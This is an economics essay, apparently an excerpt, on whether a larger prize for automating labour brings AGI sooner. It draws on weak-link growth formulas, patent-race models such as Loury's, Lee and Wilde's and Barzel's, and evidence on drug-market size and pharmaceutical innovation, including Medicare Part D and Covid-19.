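Y^(−k) = a₁Y₁^(−k) + a₂Y₂^(−k) + …, where k = (1 − σ)/σ

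The numbers a₁, a₂ and so on reflect how important each task is. In competitive markets, each term's share of the sum equals that task's share of total costs. If σ is below 1, k is positive, so when a task becomes free and its quantity grows without limit, its term shrinks to zero. Suppose the tasks that become free had a cost share of s, and nothing else changes. The sum shrinks to 1 − s of its old size, and so:

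Y(new)/Y(old) = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

At σ = 0.5 the exponent is 1 and output rises by a factor of 1/(1 − s), so making half of all work free (s = 0.5) doubles output. At σ = 0.2 the exponent is only 0.25, and the same change raises output by 19 percent. The table gives the factor for other cases.

| Cost share of the tasks that become free | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
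| 2 percent | 1.005 | 1.009 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| One third | 1.11 | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| One half | 1.19 | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |
| 95 percent | 2.1 | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

Jones and Tonetti (2026) derive this formula in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* and apply it to AI. Software accounts for about 2 percent of American GDP, so unlimited free software would add only about 2 percent to output at σ = 0.5. They take cognitive work to be a third of GDP. If it were free, output would rise by just under a fifth at their preferred value of σ = 0.3.

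Jones and Tonetti base their case for a low σ partly on estimates of how easily machines replace workers in production as a whole. These estimates are nearly always below 1, and a review of many studies suggests about 0.3. Jones and Tonetti argue that the true σ between tasks should be lower still, because the estimates include the effect of switching tasks from workers to machines. They also point to computers, which have become vastly cheaper. The share of American business income that goes to computers rose to 4.3 percent around 2000 but has since fallen to 3.0 percent, because buyers used far more computing but not enough to make up for the lower price.

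This is bad news for anyone hoping to sell machine labour. Take an economy that produces $100 trillion a year, half of it from tasks that AI can do, with σ = 0.5. As the price of the automated tasks falls relative to the others, the results are:

| Price of automated tasks relative to other tasks | Total output | Revenue from automated tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Same as before | $100 trillion | $50 trillion |
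| One tenth | $152 trillion | $37 trillion |
| One hundredth | $182 trillion | $17 trillion |
| Zero | $200 trillion | $0 |

At a tenth of the relative price, buyers use only about three times as much automated work relative to the rest. As the price falls, society's gain keeps growing but the sellers' revenue shrinks. Most of the new income goes to whoever supplies the weak links. In slides for a talk on the same subject, Jones notes that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton advised people in 2016 to stop training radiologists. There are now more radiologists than before, and they earn more. Reading scans is only part of their job, and automating one part can make the rest more valuable.

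The formula probably understates the gain, because it keeps the number of people doing the remaining tasks the same. If half of all work became free, labour were the only input, and everyone who lost their old work could do the remaining tasks equally well, twice as many people would do those tasks. Output would then be twice what the formula gives, or 4 times its original level at σ = 0.5 and about 2.4 times at σ = 0.2. Retraining half the workforce would take a long time, so the formula's own figures may be closer to the gain in the early years.

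Over longer periods, growth depends on how fast the weak links disappear. Jones and Tonetti simulate an economy in which automation helps produce new ideas, which lead to further automation. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes, but not until around 2060. These results are preliminary and depend on ChatGPT's estimates of how many tasks companies have automated in the past. In *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blogger who heard Jones speak accepts much of the analysis but expects automation to come sooner. Mainly for that reason, the blogger expects growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040, compared with 13 percent in Jones's fastest scenario.

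Full AGI would change the argument. In *Taking AGI Literally*, a 2026 draft, Cunningham uses the strict definition of AGI, which includes physical work, so if any task still needs a person, AGI hasn't arrived. He imagines starting with 100 million machine workers, one for each top AI chip he expects to exist in 2030, and doubling their number every year. Before long the economy would also roughly double every year.

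Cunningham is right that human weak links can't limit an economy with AGI in this sense. His count of one chip per worker is less secure, because the brain estimates that Restrepo cites would require 10 to 1,000 chips per worker. Cunningham also accepts that land, energy and minerals would eventually limit growth, and their owners could then charge more, as radiologists can now.

A system that did only cognitive work would still leave plumbers, nurses and builders as weak links. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) changes one assumption in Restrepo's model, so that computers can never do some essential physical task. People then keep doing that task however much computing power there is. The developer of the first AI system to do all remote work might capture less value than it hoped, because much of the benefit would go to people who work with their hands.

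### Taxes, regulation and public ownership

Governments could also take part of the gain. They now raise much of their revenue by taxing pay, so if the labour share fell towards zero they would have to tax something else. Computing power would be an obvious choice, since its owners would receive most of the income. Restrepo mentions that governments could tax this income to fund a universal income, or treat computing power as a public resource, like land, and distribute the returns. In the second case, a private developer could earn money only by selling its methods to a government that owned the data centres.

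How much a tax would reduce the prize depends on what is taxed. A 50 percent tax on the profits from AGI would halve it. A tax on AI chips, which Jones suggests as a way to fund safety research, would raise every seller's costs, and in a competitive market customers would pay most of it through higher prices. Jones thinks the United States could easily justify spending a third of 1 percent of its GDP, or about $100 billion, on AI safety. That would be a small deduction from a prize of several trillion dollars a year.

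Regulation can reduce the prize by delaying it. At a discount rate of 10 percent, a five-year delay cuts its present value by 38 percent. A permanent ban of the kind Aguirre wants would cut that value to zero if governments could enforce the ban. Cunningham doubts that rules would hold back such a powerful technology for long, because the rewards for evading them would be large. But governments could tax AGI without stopping people from using it, and a data centre that uses a gigawatt of electricity is hard to hide.

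Some policies would increase a developer's reward. A government that feared falling behind another country might subsidise a developer or protect it from competition, though the government would probably ask for a good deal of control in return.

### From a small share to a large prize

The range of possible profits is very wide. At the low end, if machines did all of today's paid work at a tenth of the wage, and a tenth of the sellers' revenue were profit, the industry would earn $600 billion a year, or 1 percent of the wage bill. At the high end, Russell estimates that general-purpose AI could add $674 trillion a year to world output. If developers captured 2 percent of that, as Nordhaus's average innovator did, they would earn about $13.5 trillion a year. If they captured more than about 9 percent, their profits would exceed today's entire wage bill.

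Even the low figure could justify a great deal of spending. A permanent profit of $600 billion a year is worth $6 trillion at a discount rate of 10 percent, or $2.3 trillion if it starts ten years later. If investors gave the attempt a 10 percent chance of success, they could reasonably spend up to $230 billion on it now, enough for six of the one-gigawatt data centres that Epoch AI describes. At a 1 percent chance, the limit would be $23 billion, less than the cost of one data centre.

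## In theory, how much sooner does a bigger prize bring a breakthrough?

Investors could reasonably spend hundreds of billions of dollars on AGI even if its developer kept only a small part of its value. Whether that spending would bring AGI sooner, and by how much, is a separate question. Economists have studied a simpler version of it since the late 1970s using models of patent races, in which several companies try to make the same invention and only the first to succeed gets paid.

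### How a patent race works

Suppose a company runs a research project with a constant hazard rate of 5 percent a year. On average, it will succeed after 20 years. If three companies run such projects independently, their hazard rates add up to 15 percent a year, and the average wait for the first success falls to just under seven years. Each company has a one in three chance of succeeding first.

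In Loury's model (*Market Structure and Innovation*, 1979), each company pays for all its research at the start, and a larger payment buys a higher hazard rate. When another company joins the race, the others spend less, because each is now less likely to win. The combined hazard rate still rises, so the invention comes sooner.

Lee and Wilde (1980) replied to Loury in a paper with the same main title, *Market Structure and Innovation*, and changed one assumption. In their model, companies pay for research year by year and stop when one of them wins. This reversed one of Loury's conclusions: when another company joins, each of the others spends more. A rival's early success wastes the money a company has already spent, but if the company pays by the year, it also spares it any further spending.

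In both versions, a larger prize justifies more research, which brings the expected date of the breakthrough forward. In *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D*, Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980) also found that competition in research increases innovation, possibly beyond what is best for society. Companies may do research too fast and take too few risks.

The models disagree on many other questions. Pollock (2008), in *The Economics of Knowledge*, reviews what they imply about the number of competitors, how risky their projects are and how long monopolies last, and finds that the answer is often "it depends on the model". He also notes that most of the models assume that every company pursues the same known goal and that everyone knows how spending affects the chance of reaching it. These are strong assumptions for AGI, since researchers disagree about which methods could produce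 it and how much work remains.

Most of the early models also leave out accumulated knowledge, so a company that has spent ten years on the problem is no more likely to succeed tomorrow than one that started this morning. Fudenberg and colleagues (1983) objected in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* that such a contest is not really a race, because nobody can pull ahead.

### From the prize to the date

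A simple version of these models is enough to show how the size of the prize affects the date. Let X be the amount that all companies together spend on research each year, and let λ be the hazard rate of the breakthrough:

λ = aX^ε

The number a reflects how easy the problem is. The exponent ε, which lies between 0 and 1, measures how strongly the hazard rate responds to spending. If ε is 0.5, companies have to quadruple their spending to double the hazard rate. In Loury's model, projects are independent, so their hazard rates simply add together. An ε below 1 allows for companies that duplicate each other's work or bid for the same few researchers.

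Companies keep joining as long as they expect to make money. A company that does 1 percent of the research has 1 percent of the hazard rate, so in a short period it can expect to gain 0.01λV for every 0.01X it spends, where V is the value of the prize on the day somebody wins it. Joining stops being profitable when:

λV = X

Lee and Wilde's formula for expected profit gives the same condition if companies have no start-up costs. The discount rate drops out, because it reduces expected income and expected costs in the same proportion. Putting the two equations together gives:

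X = (aV)^(1/(1−ε))

λ = a^(1/(1−ε)) × V^(ε/(1−ε))

The hazard rate is therefore proportional to V^(ε/(1−ε)), and the average wait is 1/λ. If ε is 0.5, the exponent is 1, so a tenfold prize cuts the average wait tenfold. If ε is 0.25, the exponent is only one third, and the same increase cuts the wait by a factor of about 2.2. Starting from an average wait of ten years, the results are:

| Size of the prize | Wait if ε = 0.1 | Wait if ε = 0.25 | Wait if ε = 0.5 |
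|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 years | 10 years | 10 years |
| Twice as large | 9.3 years | 7.9 years | 5 years |
| Ten times as large | 7.7 years | 4.6 years | 1 year |
| A hundred times as large | 6.0 years | 2.2 years | 5 weeks |

Nobody has measured ε for AGI, and the table shows how much the result depends on it. At ε = 0.75, a prize ten times as large would cut a ten-year wait to less than four days, which is a good reason to distrust the formula when ε is high.

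The tenfold speed-up at ε = 0.5 also requires a hundredfold increase in research spending. With a prize of $6 trillion, the low estimate from earlier, and an average wait of ten years, companies would spend $600 billion a year on research. A prize of $60 trillion would raise that to $60 trillion a year, which is about as much as the world pays all its workers. Companies could not find enough chips, electricity or researchers to spend it on. If they could raise their spending only tenfold, the average wait would fall to 3.2 years at ε = 0.5, or to 5.6 years at ε = 0.25.

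The wait also depends on when companies pay for research. If they paid for everything at the start, as Loury assumed, their total spending could never exceed the prize. At a discount rate of 10 percent and ε = 0.5, a prize ten times as large would then cut the average wait from 10 years to 2.5 years, rather than to one year.

The assumption of free entry also makes the date more sensitive to the prize. Under free entry, competitors keep joining until they have used up all the expected profit, whereas a company that was alone from the start would stop adding researchers when the next one was expected to bring in less than they cost. But once knowledge accumulates, a leader can get so far ahead that its rivals give up. In some of the models that Pollock reviews, the leader then behaves as if it had no competitors.

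With the $6 trillion prize, ε = 0.5 and a discount rate of 10 percent, a single company would do best to spend about $103 billion a year, and the average wait would be 24 years. If the prize were ten times as large, the company would spend $3.2 trillion a year and wait 4.3 years on average. The larger prize still shortens the wait considerably, but by a factor of 5.6 instead of ten.

### Steps that money cannot hurry

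In all these calculations, companies can start work on the breakthrough at once. Suppose instead that the breakthrough depends on other discoveries or equipment that will take 20 years to arrive, however much anyone spends on AGI, and that it takes another ten years on average after that. The average wait is then 30 years in total.

At ε = 0.5, making the prize ten times larger cuts the total from 30 years to 21. At ε = 0.25, the same increase cuts it only to about 24.6 years, and a hundredfold increase to 22.2. No prize can cut the total below 20 years.

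In this example, companies would also have little reason to spend money during the first 20 years. Spending could therefore stay low for a long time despite a huge market, then jump when the prerequisites arrived. This could be one reason investors put little money into AI in the twentieth century.

If money can speed up some of the prerequisites, the calculation underestimates how much sooner a bigger prize brings a breakthrough. Money can speed up growth in computing power, for example, although new chip factories and power stations take years to build.

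### When nobody knows how hard the problem is

So far, we have assumed that everyone in the race knows a, the number that reflects how easy the problem is. In practice, people's guesses about a can differ by far more than any plausible change in the prize.

Suppose companies expect an average wait of ten years and spend accordingly, but the problem is ten times harder than they think. The average wait will then be 100 years. If they kept making the same mistake, a prize ten times as large would bring the average wait back to ten years at ε = 0.5. At ε = 0.25, the prize would have to be a thousand times as large.

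John McCarthy guessed that general-purpose AI would take between five and 500 years, a hundredfold range. At ε = 0.25, a prize ten times as large would change that to between about two and 230 years. Someone as uncertain as McCarthy would learn much more about the date from a good estimate of the difficulty than from a good estimate of the prize.

If the approach cannot work at all, a is zero, and so is the hazard rate, however much companies spend. Suppose there is an even chance that an approach can work, and that, if it can, companies spend enough to give it a hazard rate of 10 percent a year. An approach that can work then has a 63 percent chance of succeeding within ten years, so the overall chance is half that, or about 32 percent. If a larger prize raises the hazard rate tenfold, the overall chance rises to just under 50 percent. No prize can raise it further than 50 percent, because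 there is an even chance that the approach cannot work.

With a bigger prize, researchers find out sooner whether an approach can work. An observer who starts with even odds that it can should still give it a 27 percent chance after ten years without success at the original rate, but only about a 1 in 22,000 chance after ten such years at the higher rate. Heavy spending that fails is strong evidence against an approach, provided the money went into research that could have succeeded.

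Both calculations keep spending constant for simplicity. Real investors would probably spend less as their doubts grew, so a sound but difficult approach could run out of money before it worked.

Economists have studied a similar problem, in which companies decide whether to adopt an existing technology that may not be profitable. *The Timing of New Technology Adoption* (Hoppe, 2002) describes a 1982 model by Richard Jensen in which a company collects evidence until it is confident enough to adopt. In later models from the same survey, evidence is costly, so a company may reject a technology that would have been profitable. In others, each company prefers to let another try first, and there is some chance that none ever does.

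Such delays can be long. Hoppe gives the example of the basic oxygen furnace, a major advance in steelmaking developed in 1949. No major American producer adopted it until 1964, but by 1980 it accounted for 80 percent of American steel capacity. A larger market makes companies willing to try something with a lower chance of success, but it doesn't help them work out what that chance is.

### Barzel's race for a growing market

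Market size is a much better guide to when an invention will arrive if everyone already knows that it is possible and what it would cost. Yoram Barzel studied this case in *Optimal timing of innovations* (1968), a decade before the patent-race models, and warned that rivalry can lead to "premature applications of discoveries" (quoted in Pollock).

Suppose an invention costs $10 billion, and the profit from it would grow 5 percent a year along with its market. At a discount rate of 10 percent, a company with no rivals should wait until the first year's profit would be $1 billion. Before then, the company saves more by delaying the $10 billion expense for a year than it loses in profit.

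A company with rivals can't afford to wait, because someone else would take the whole market. As soon as the invention is worth more than it costs, somebody will make it. By the formula C/(r − g) for a growing income, this happens when the first year's profit would be only $500 million:

$0.5 billion / (0.10 − 0.05) = $10 billion

At 5 percent growth, profits take about 14 years to double from $500 million to $1 billion, so rivalry brings the invention forward by that long. Rivalry also eliminates all the profit the winner could have made by waiting.

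In *The Nature and Function of the Patent System*, Kitch explains that Barzel compared unclaimed inventions to fisheries and oil pools, which people use up too quickly when the first comer can take everything. Barzel suggested auctioning the exclusive right to develop an invention, so that its owner could wait for the right time to develop it. Kitch thought patents already allowed this, much as a mining claim lets a prospector develop a site without hurrying to beat the neighbours.

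When racing leads to an earlier patent, the patent also expires earlier, so the public gets free use of the invention sooner. *Rethinking the Prospect Theory of Patents* (Duffy, 2004) points out this advantage, which the comparison above leaves out.

In Barzel's setting, the investment is made once the market is large enough. If the market grows by 5 percent a year, making it ten times as large at every date would bring the invention forward by about 47 years. If the cost of the invention were also falling by 30 percent a year, the difference would be only about six years, because the falling cost would soon make the smaller market worth entering too.

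Inventors will also wait until their own share of the benefit is large enough, however much everyone else would gain. If they kept only 2 percent, the average Nordhaus estimated, the $10 billion invention would not be worthwhile to them until the total benefit reached $25 billion a year. The best time for society to invest is when the benefit reaches $1 billion a year, so the invention would come about 66 years too late. With these growth and discount rates, rivalry brings the invention too early only if inventors keep more than half the benefit.

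Quick imitation can make companies wait even when the market is large enough for them to break even. *Dynamic competition and intellectual property rights in a model of product development* (Billette de Villemeur, Ruble and Versaevel, 2019) models two companies considering the same new product. If imitation is cheap, each company would rather copy the other than go first, so both delay. If the winner can keep the whole market, the companies race to invest as soon as they can break even, as in Barzel's argument. Delay is more likely when the market is growing quickly and unpredictably.

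That describes AI quite well, since rivals copy each other's methods and the market is fast-growing and hard to predict. Yet AI companies are not waiting for each other. They may expect an early lead to be worth more than the model assumes, for example because it attracts customers or speeds up their later research.

Barzel's argument applies to AGI only if companies know how to build it. Suppose they knew that $10 trillion would certainly buy it, and that profits would start at once and grow by 5 percent a year. At a discount rate of 10 percent, they would break even with a first-year profit of $500 billion, less than 1 percent of what workers worldwide are paid. If one company could not raise the money, a group of companies or governments probably could. On these assumptions, the market is already large enough to justify building AGI, so a larger one would not bring it sooner. Investors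 cannot build AGI today because nobody has a working design.

### When progress takes more and more research

Prizes can also grow without speeding up progress, because each new step takes more work than the last. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb compared the amount of research in several fields with the rate of progress it produced.

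Computer chips are their best-known example. For decades, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, a pattern called Moore's law. Bloom and his colleagues found that each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers in recent years as it had in the early 1970s. They also estimated that research productivity across the American economy, measured as growth per researcher, had fallen by a factor of 41 since the 1930s, or more than 5 percent a year.

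Companies could afford so many chip researchers because the market for chips was enormous and growing. In that sense demand kept Moore's law going, but did not make the doublings come faster. If ε were 0.5 and the problem had stayed equally hard, 18 times as much research would have sped up progress about fourfold. Since the pace stayed roughly the same, the number a must have fallen to about a quarter of its original value.

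The chip industry made a long series of improvements, each starting from where the last one ended. AGI could be different because it is a single goal. Every advance in computing or neuroscience might reduce the work left to reach it, so *a* could rise even while further progress in those fields became harder. A large market would then coincide with faster progress but would not be its only cause.

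The results suggest that progress speeds up by a smaller proportion than research spending rises, contrary to the common assumption that the two proportions are equal. This shortfall may be smaller in AI research than in other fields, because AI systems can do a growing share of the work themselves.

### A worked example from AI

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, includes this feedback in a model of three competing AI companies. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, starts when an AI system can already automate machine learning engineering, and ends when one surpasses human scientists in every field. The speed of progress depends on how capable AI already is and on how much computing power the companies give to research:

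speed of progress = research productivity × (computing power used for research)^ε

Gan sets ε at 0.5. Research productivity rises tenfold between the start and the end, because better AI helps more with research. Total computing power doubles every six months. When the companies give half of it to research, they reach the end in 18 months.

If the companies give only a quarter of their computing power to research, they take 22.1 months. Halving the share delays them by about four months, or 23 percent. The delay would be 18 months if speed were proportional to computing power. At ε = 0.5, it would be 7.5 months if total computing power stayed constant. The delay in the model is shorter because computing power keeps growing, so a slower company has more of it for the later stages.

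By the same formula, cutting the research share from 50 percent to 5 percent would stretch the 18 months to about 33. Giving the companies ten times as much computing power at the start would shorten them to about eight. Large changes in resources move the date by months, partly because the whole period is short and AI is already doing much of the research.

The companies go this fast in Gan's model because each one gains from reaching the end before its rivals, but bears only part of the risk of catastrophe that its speed adds for everyone. If they instead all used the research share that maximised their joint payoff, they would take 69 months. By Gan's formula, they would have to cut the computing power they give to research more than 800-fold. As in Barzel's argument, rivals move much faster than they would if they could agree to wait, though here the main reason to wait is safety.

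These numbers illustrate a set of assumptions and are not forecasts of what real companies will achieve. The 18 months and the 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumes the value of ε, the growth of computing power and the tenfold rise in research productivity. He also sets the strength of the rivalry so that racing companies choose to give half their computing power to research. Their speed in the model is therefore not independent evidence of how strongly the prize drives them.

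The model also leaves out most of the uncertainty about AGI. It assumes that companies know the goal is reachable and reach it on a predictable date. The 18 months begin only once AI can automate machine learning engineering, so the model doesn't estimate how long companies will take to get to that point, or how much sooner a larger prize would get them there.

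## Do larger markets bring more new drugs, and do they bring new science?

Anyone who applies a patent-race model to AGI has to guess how strongly research responds to a larger prize. Economists have measured something close to this response in medicine.

It is usually hard to tell whether a large market attracted an invention or the invention created the market, as smartphones did. But the market for a type of drug can grow for reasons that have little to do with scientific progress, such as an ageing population or a government starting to pay for prescriptions. If more new drugs of that type then appear, the larger market is probably the reason. New drugs are also easy to count, because a regulator has to approve each one.

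### Ageing baby boomers

*Market Size in Innovation* (Acemoglu and Linn, 2004) used the ageing of the American population between 1970 and 2000 to test whether larger markets bring more new drugs. As the baby boomers grew older, the market for drugs taken mainly by young people shrank, and the market for those taken mainly by middle-aged people grew.

The two economists sorted drugs into 33 categories, such as antibiotics and contraceptives. From household surveys they estimated what share of its income each age group spent on each category. They kept these shares fixed and calculated how large each market would have been if only the number and incomes of people in each age group had changed. They called this the potential market. A new drug can barely affect it, because the calculation ignores any change in the spending shares.

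Finally, they compared the potential markets with the drugs approved by the American regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A potential market 1 percent larger was associated with about 6 percent more new drugs, including generics, which are copies of drugs whose patents have expired. Without generics, the increase was about 4 percent. For new molecular entities, which are drugs with an active ingredient never before sold in the United States, it was 4 to 6 percent.

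Acemoglu and Linn's working paper of October 2003 gives the same range of 4 to 6 percent, but for all new drugs, including generics. Their draft of January 2004 gives 7 to 10 percent for all new drugs and about 5 percent for non-generics. They regrouped the drugs and changed their statistical method between versions. The estimate is sensitive to such choices, although it stayed large throughout.

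A 4 percent increase in new drugs for every 1 percent of growth in the potential market looks implausibly large because the potential market leaves out most of the growth in what people bought. Using surveys of doctors, Acemoglu and Linn found that the use of drugs in a category also grew by about 4 percent for every 1 percent of growth in its potential market. The number of new drugs therefore grew roughly in proportion to the actual market, a market-size elasticity of about 1.

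This conversion is rough. The margin of error on the second 4 percent runs from about 1 percent to about 7, so the elasticity could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 4. Better drugs may also have caused some of the growth in use, in which case the response to the rest of the growth was more than proportional.

Companies also seem to plan for markets that do not exist yet. A drug typically takes 10 to 15 years to get from research to FDA approval. The number of new molecular entities followed the potential market five years ahead more closely than the current one, and Acemoglu and Linn concluded that drug research responds to expected market changes 10 to 20 years in advance. This supports one part of the argument about AGI, since its developers are also spending now on a market they expect later, although an ageing population is much easier to predict than AGI.

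The main weakness for this question is that Acemoglu and Linn compared drug categories with one another in the same period. This comparison would show a strong response to market size even if companies had only moved chemists from antibiotics to heart drugs and the total number of new drugs had stayed the same. When they removed the adjustment for the period, so that growth in the total also counted, the estimate fell from about 4 to 0.22 for non-generics and 0.41 for new molecular entities. They note that other changes over time could explain part of the fall.

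For AGI, it may not matter much whether money leads more people to become researchers or attracts existing researchers from other fields, as long as they work on the right problem. But the supply of people with suitable skills is limited, and companies in the same industry don't increase its total workforce by hiring from each other.

The result also depends heavily on one category. Without antibiotics, the estimates are no longer statistically significant.

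### A much smaller estimate

In *Market size and pharmaceutical innovation* (2015), Dubois, de Mouzon and colleagues found an elasticity of only 0.23, which means that a market twice as large attracts about 17 percent more new drugs. They measured market size by worldwide revenue and counted new chemical entities, which are much the same as new molecular entities.

New drugs add to a market's revenue as well as responding to it. To separate the two effects, Dubois and colleagues predicted each market's revenue from things that a new drug hardly changes in the short run, such as the number of deaths from the diseases it treats and countries' national income. They then estimated how the number of new drugs responded to predicted revenue.

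By their estimate, it takes about $2.5 billion of extra revenue to bring one more drug to market. This is plausible. If making and distributing the drug costs half of that, $1.25 billion is left, and the estimates they cite for the cost of developing a drug range from $800 million to $1 billion.

The main weakness is that the revenue data cover only 11 years, while drugs sell for about 20. Dubois and colleagues explain in a 2011 version of the paper that they filled in the missing years from the average sales pattern of similar drugs. In that version, the elasticity ranged from 0.06 to 0.40 depending on the method, and their preferred estimate was 0.25, equivalent to $1.8 billion per new drug.

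They compare this figure directly with Acemoglu and Linn's elasticity of 4 and note that the older estimate is more than ten times as large. Most of the gap arises because the 4 measures the response to potential market size, while the 0.25 measures the response to actual revenue. When converted to actual market size, Acemoglu and Linn's elasticity is about 1, which is about four times the newer estimate.

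Several differences in method could explain the remaining gap. Acemoglu and Linn's main estimates covered only the American market and measured demand for a whole category at a single point in time. Dubois and colleagues used sales in 14 countries and added up what each new drug would earn over its lifetime. They also object that Acemoglu and Linn counted generics and new forms of existing drugs. The largest estimate did include these, but that explains little of the gap, because Acemoglu and Linn got about the same result for new molecular entities as for all non-generics. Dubois and colleagues concede that it is hard to know how much the differences in method matter.

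There are good reasons to expect an elasticity below 1. Dubois and colleagues use a model in which N drugs share a market of m patients equally. With more drugs to choose from, each has closer substitutes, so its price falls to t/N, where t reflects how much patients' needs differ. The revenue of each drug is then:

(m/N) × (t/N) = mt/N²

Companies keep adding drugs until this revenue only just covers K, the cost of developing one, which gives:

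N = √(mt/K)

A market four times as large therefore supports only twice as many drugs, an elasticity of 0.5. Most of the earlier estimates that Dubois and colleagues review are close to this. Their own estimate is lower, and they suggest the industry may be running out of "low-hanging fruit". If companies pursue the best ideas first, each further drug costs more than the last.

The difference between these estimates matters in practice because Medicare, the American public health insurance for older people, began paying negotiated prices for some widely used drugs in January 2026. If lower prices cut the expected revenue from new drugs by 10 percent, an elasticity of 0.23 implies about 2 percent fewer new drugs, and an elasticity of 1 implies 10 percent fewer. Drug approvals don't yet show which estimate is right, because companies began work on most of the drugs now reaching the market well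 before Congress authorized the negotiations in 2022.

The blog Healthcare Economist (2025) describes a recent review of the evidence by University of Southern California researchers, who preferred computer models fitted to real data and studies that follow the same groups over time. Acemoglu and Linn's study and the one by Dubois and colleagues both follow the same groups over time, so this preference doesn't favour either.

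### Products on the shelf

Policy changes can enlarge a market much faster than ageing does. Amy Finkelstein's 2004 study of vaccines, which Acemoglu and Linn summarise, examined three such changes. In 1986 the American government set up a fund to protect the makers of certain childhood vaccines against lawsuits. In 1991 it recommended vaccinating all infants against hepatitis B, and in 1993 Medicare began to pay for flu vaccinations. Each change made vaccines against particular diseases more profitable, and companies then started significantly more clinical trials of new vaccines against those diseases.

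The study covers only six diseases, and many vaccines that enter trials never reach patients. Finkelstein took the speed of the response as a sign that companies already had a "substantial reservoir of technologically feasible products" and could begin trials without discovering anything new. She found no comparable increase in patents, which usually come earlier than trials.

The largest change of this kind was Medicare Part D, which became law in December 2003 and took effect in January 2006. Before then, Medicare did not pay for most drugs that people took at home. *Market Size and Research* (Byrski, Gaessler and Higgins, 2021) puts the expected public cost at $800 billion over the first ten years. The market grew most for drugs that treat diseases of old age and hardly at all for drugs taken mainly by children.

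*The Impact of Medicare Part D on Pharmaceutical R&D* (Blume-Kohout and Sood, final version 2013) compared types of drugs that older people use heavily with types they use less. After the law passed, companies had significantly more drugs of the heavily used types in clinical development, and companies that specialised in those types spent more on research. Healthcare Economist quotes one of the paper's results, an elasticity of about 2.8 for drug approvals from 2008 onwards.

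That response is very strong, but it is unlikely to reflect new discoveries. Approvals began to rise less than five years after Congress passed the law, and a drug normally takes at least twice as long to develop. Byrski and colleagues found an even faster effect. In 2004 and 2005, before the insurance had paid for any prescriptions, approvals rose by about 2.5 percent for each additional percentage point in the share of a disease's patients who were on Medicare. Companies must have sped up work on drugs that were already close to approval.

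Byrski and colleagues also cite work by David Dranove and others, who found that the later increase in clinical trials came mainly from less scientifically novel drugs. When the market for a treatment grows, companies seem to first finish the drugs they are already developing and then try variations on known drugs.

### Did the larger market bring new science?

Byrski and colleagues asked whether Part D had also changed the research that future drugs would come from. For each of 129 groups of diseases, they calculated the share of patients who were on Medicare before the law passed. The share ranged from almost zero to 97 percent, the figure for Alzheimer's disease. They also counted the scientific papers on each group from 1997 to 2016, about 450,000 in total. If a larger market attracts research, papers on the diseases of old age should have increased faster after 2003 than papers on other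 diseases.

The table shows the estimated effect by 2015–16 on a disease whose Medicare share was 23 percentage points higher than another's. That gap is one standard deviation, a typical difference between diseases in the sample.

| Outcome | Estimated increase | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| New drug candidates | 20.2 percent | Yes |
| All scientific papers | 6.9 percent | No |
| Papers with an author at a company | 22.7 percent | Yes |
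| Papers with an author at a teaching hospital | 7.9 percent | No |
| Papers with an author at a university | 5.8 percent | No |
| Papers with an author at the National Institutes of Health | About zero | No |

The larger market brought more drug candidates, but Byrski and colleagues found no causal effect on research as a whole. Company scientists published more, mostly on clinical trials and pharmaceutical products, but much of this extra work was a by-product of developing drugs. The increase disappeared among companies' more basic papers.

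This finding bears more directly on breakthroughs than any other from medicine, and it fits the earlier studies. Neither Acemoglu and Linn nor Finkelstein found a significant link between the American market and patents. Demand seems to affect the last stages of development strongly and the first stages weakly.

Larger markets could have a moderate effect on science that the data are too noisy to detect. The estimate for all papers is 0.3 percent per percentage point of Medicare share, and the margin of error extends to about 0.9 percent, which is as large as the effect on drug candidates.

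Ten years may also be too short, since a young scientist who chose a field because of Part D would have needed years of training before publishing much. And the count includes only papers that a medical library had labelled with a particular disease, so it would miss a discovery about how all cells work, even though such a discovery might matter more than any of the papers counted.

Another possible explanation is that Part D gave patients more money for drugs but did not make more people ill, and academic scientists may well care about how many people have a disease but not how much those people can spend. In 2011, Jay Bhattacharya and Mikko Packalen found that medical research does respond to how common a disease is, though they could not separate the effect of scientists' wish to be useful from that of the profit motive.

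Byrski and colleagues published a version of the paper in the *Academy of Management Proceedings* in 2022.

How far this applies to AI depends partly on who does the research. In 2003, 78 percent of the medical papers in the sample had an author at a university and only 5 percent had one at a company. University scientists mostly live on salaries and public grants, so a larger drug market affects them only indirectly. In AI, companies pay for much of the most advanced research, and their researchers can become rich if it succeeds. The prize should therefore influence AI research more than the drug market influences biology.

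But when the drug market grew, company scientists did more applied work and no more basic science. The response to Part D gives some support to the idea that the value of human labour will bring AGI sooner, provided that better versions of today's methods are enough to reach it. If AGI needs a new scientific idea, the same evidence suggests that companies may spend heavily without looking for one.

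### Covid-19

The response to Covid-19 was far larger than any of these elasticities suggest. Agarwal and Gaule (2022), in *What drives innovation?*, compared the number of clinical trials for different diseases with the size of their markets and found an elasticity of about 0.5 in normal times. Researchers started between 7 and 20 times as many Covid-19 trials as the disease's market size implied. The number of trials for all diseases rose by 38 percent in 2020, with little sign that Covid-19 had displaced other work.

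The response to Covid-19 is good evidence that a research effort can grow very quickly, which Acemoglu and Linn's comparison between categories could not show. It is weaker evidence that the prospect of profit drives such growth. Public institutions ran most of the Covid-19 trials, and governments paid for much of the development and ordered vaccines before anyone knew whether they would work. Scientists also had urgent reasons besides profit to help.

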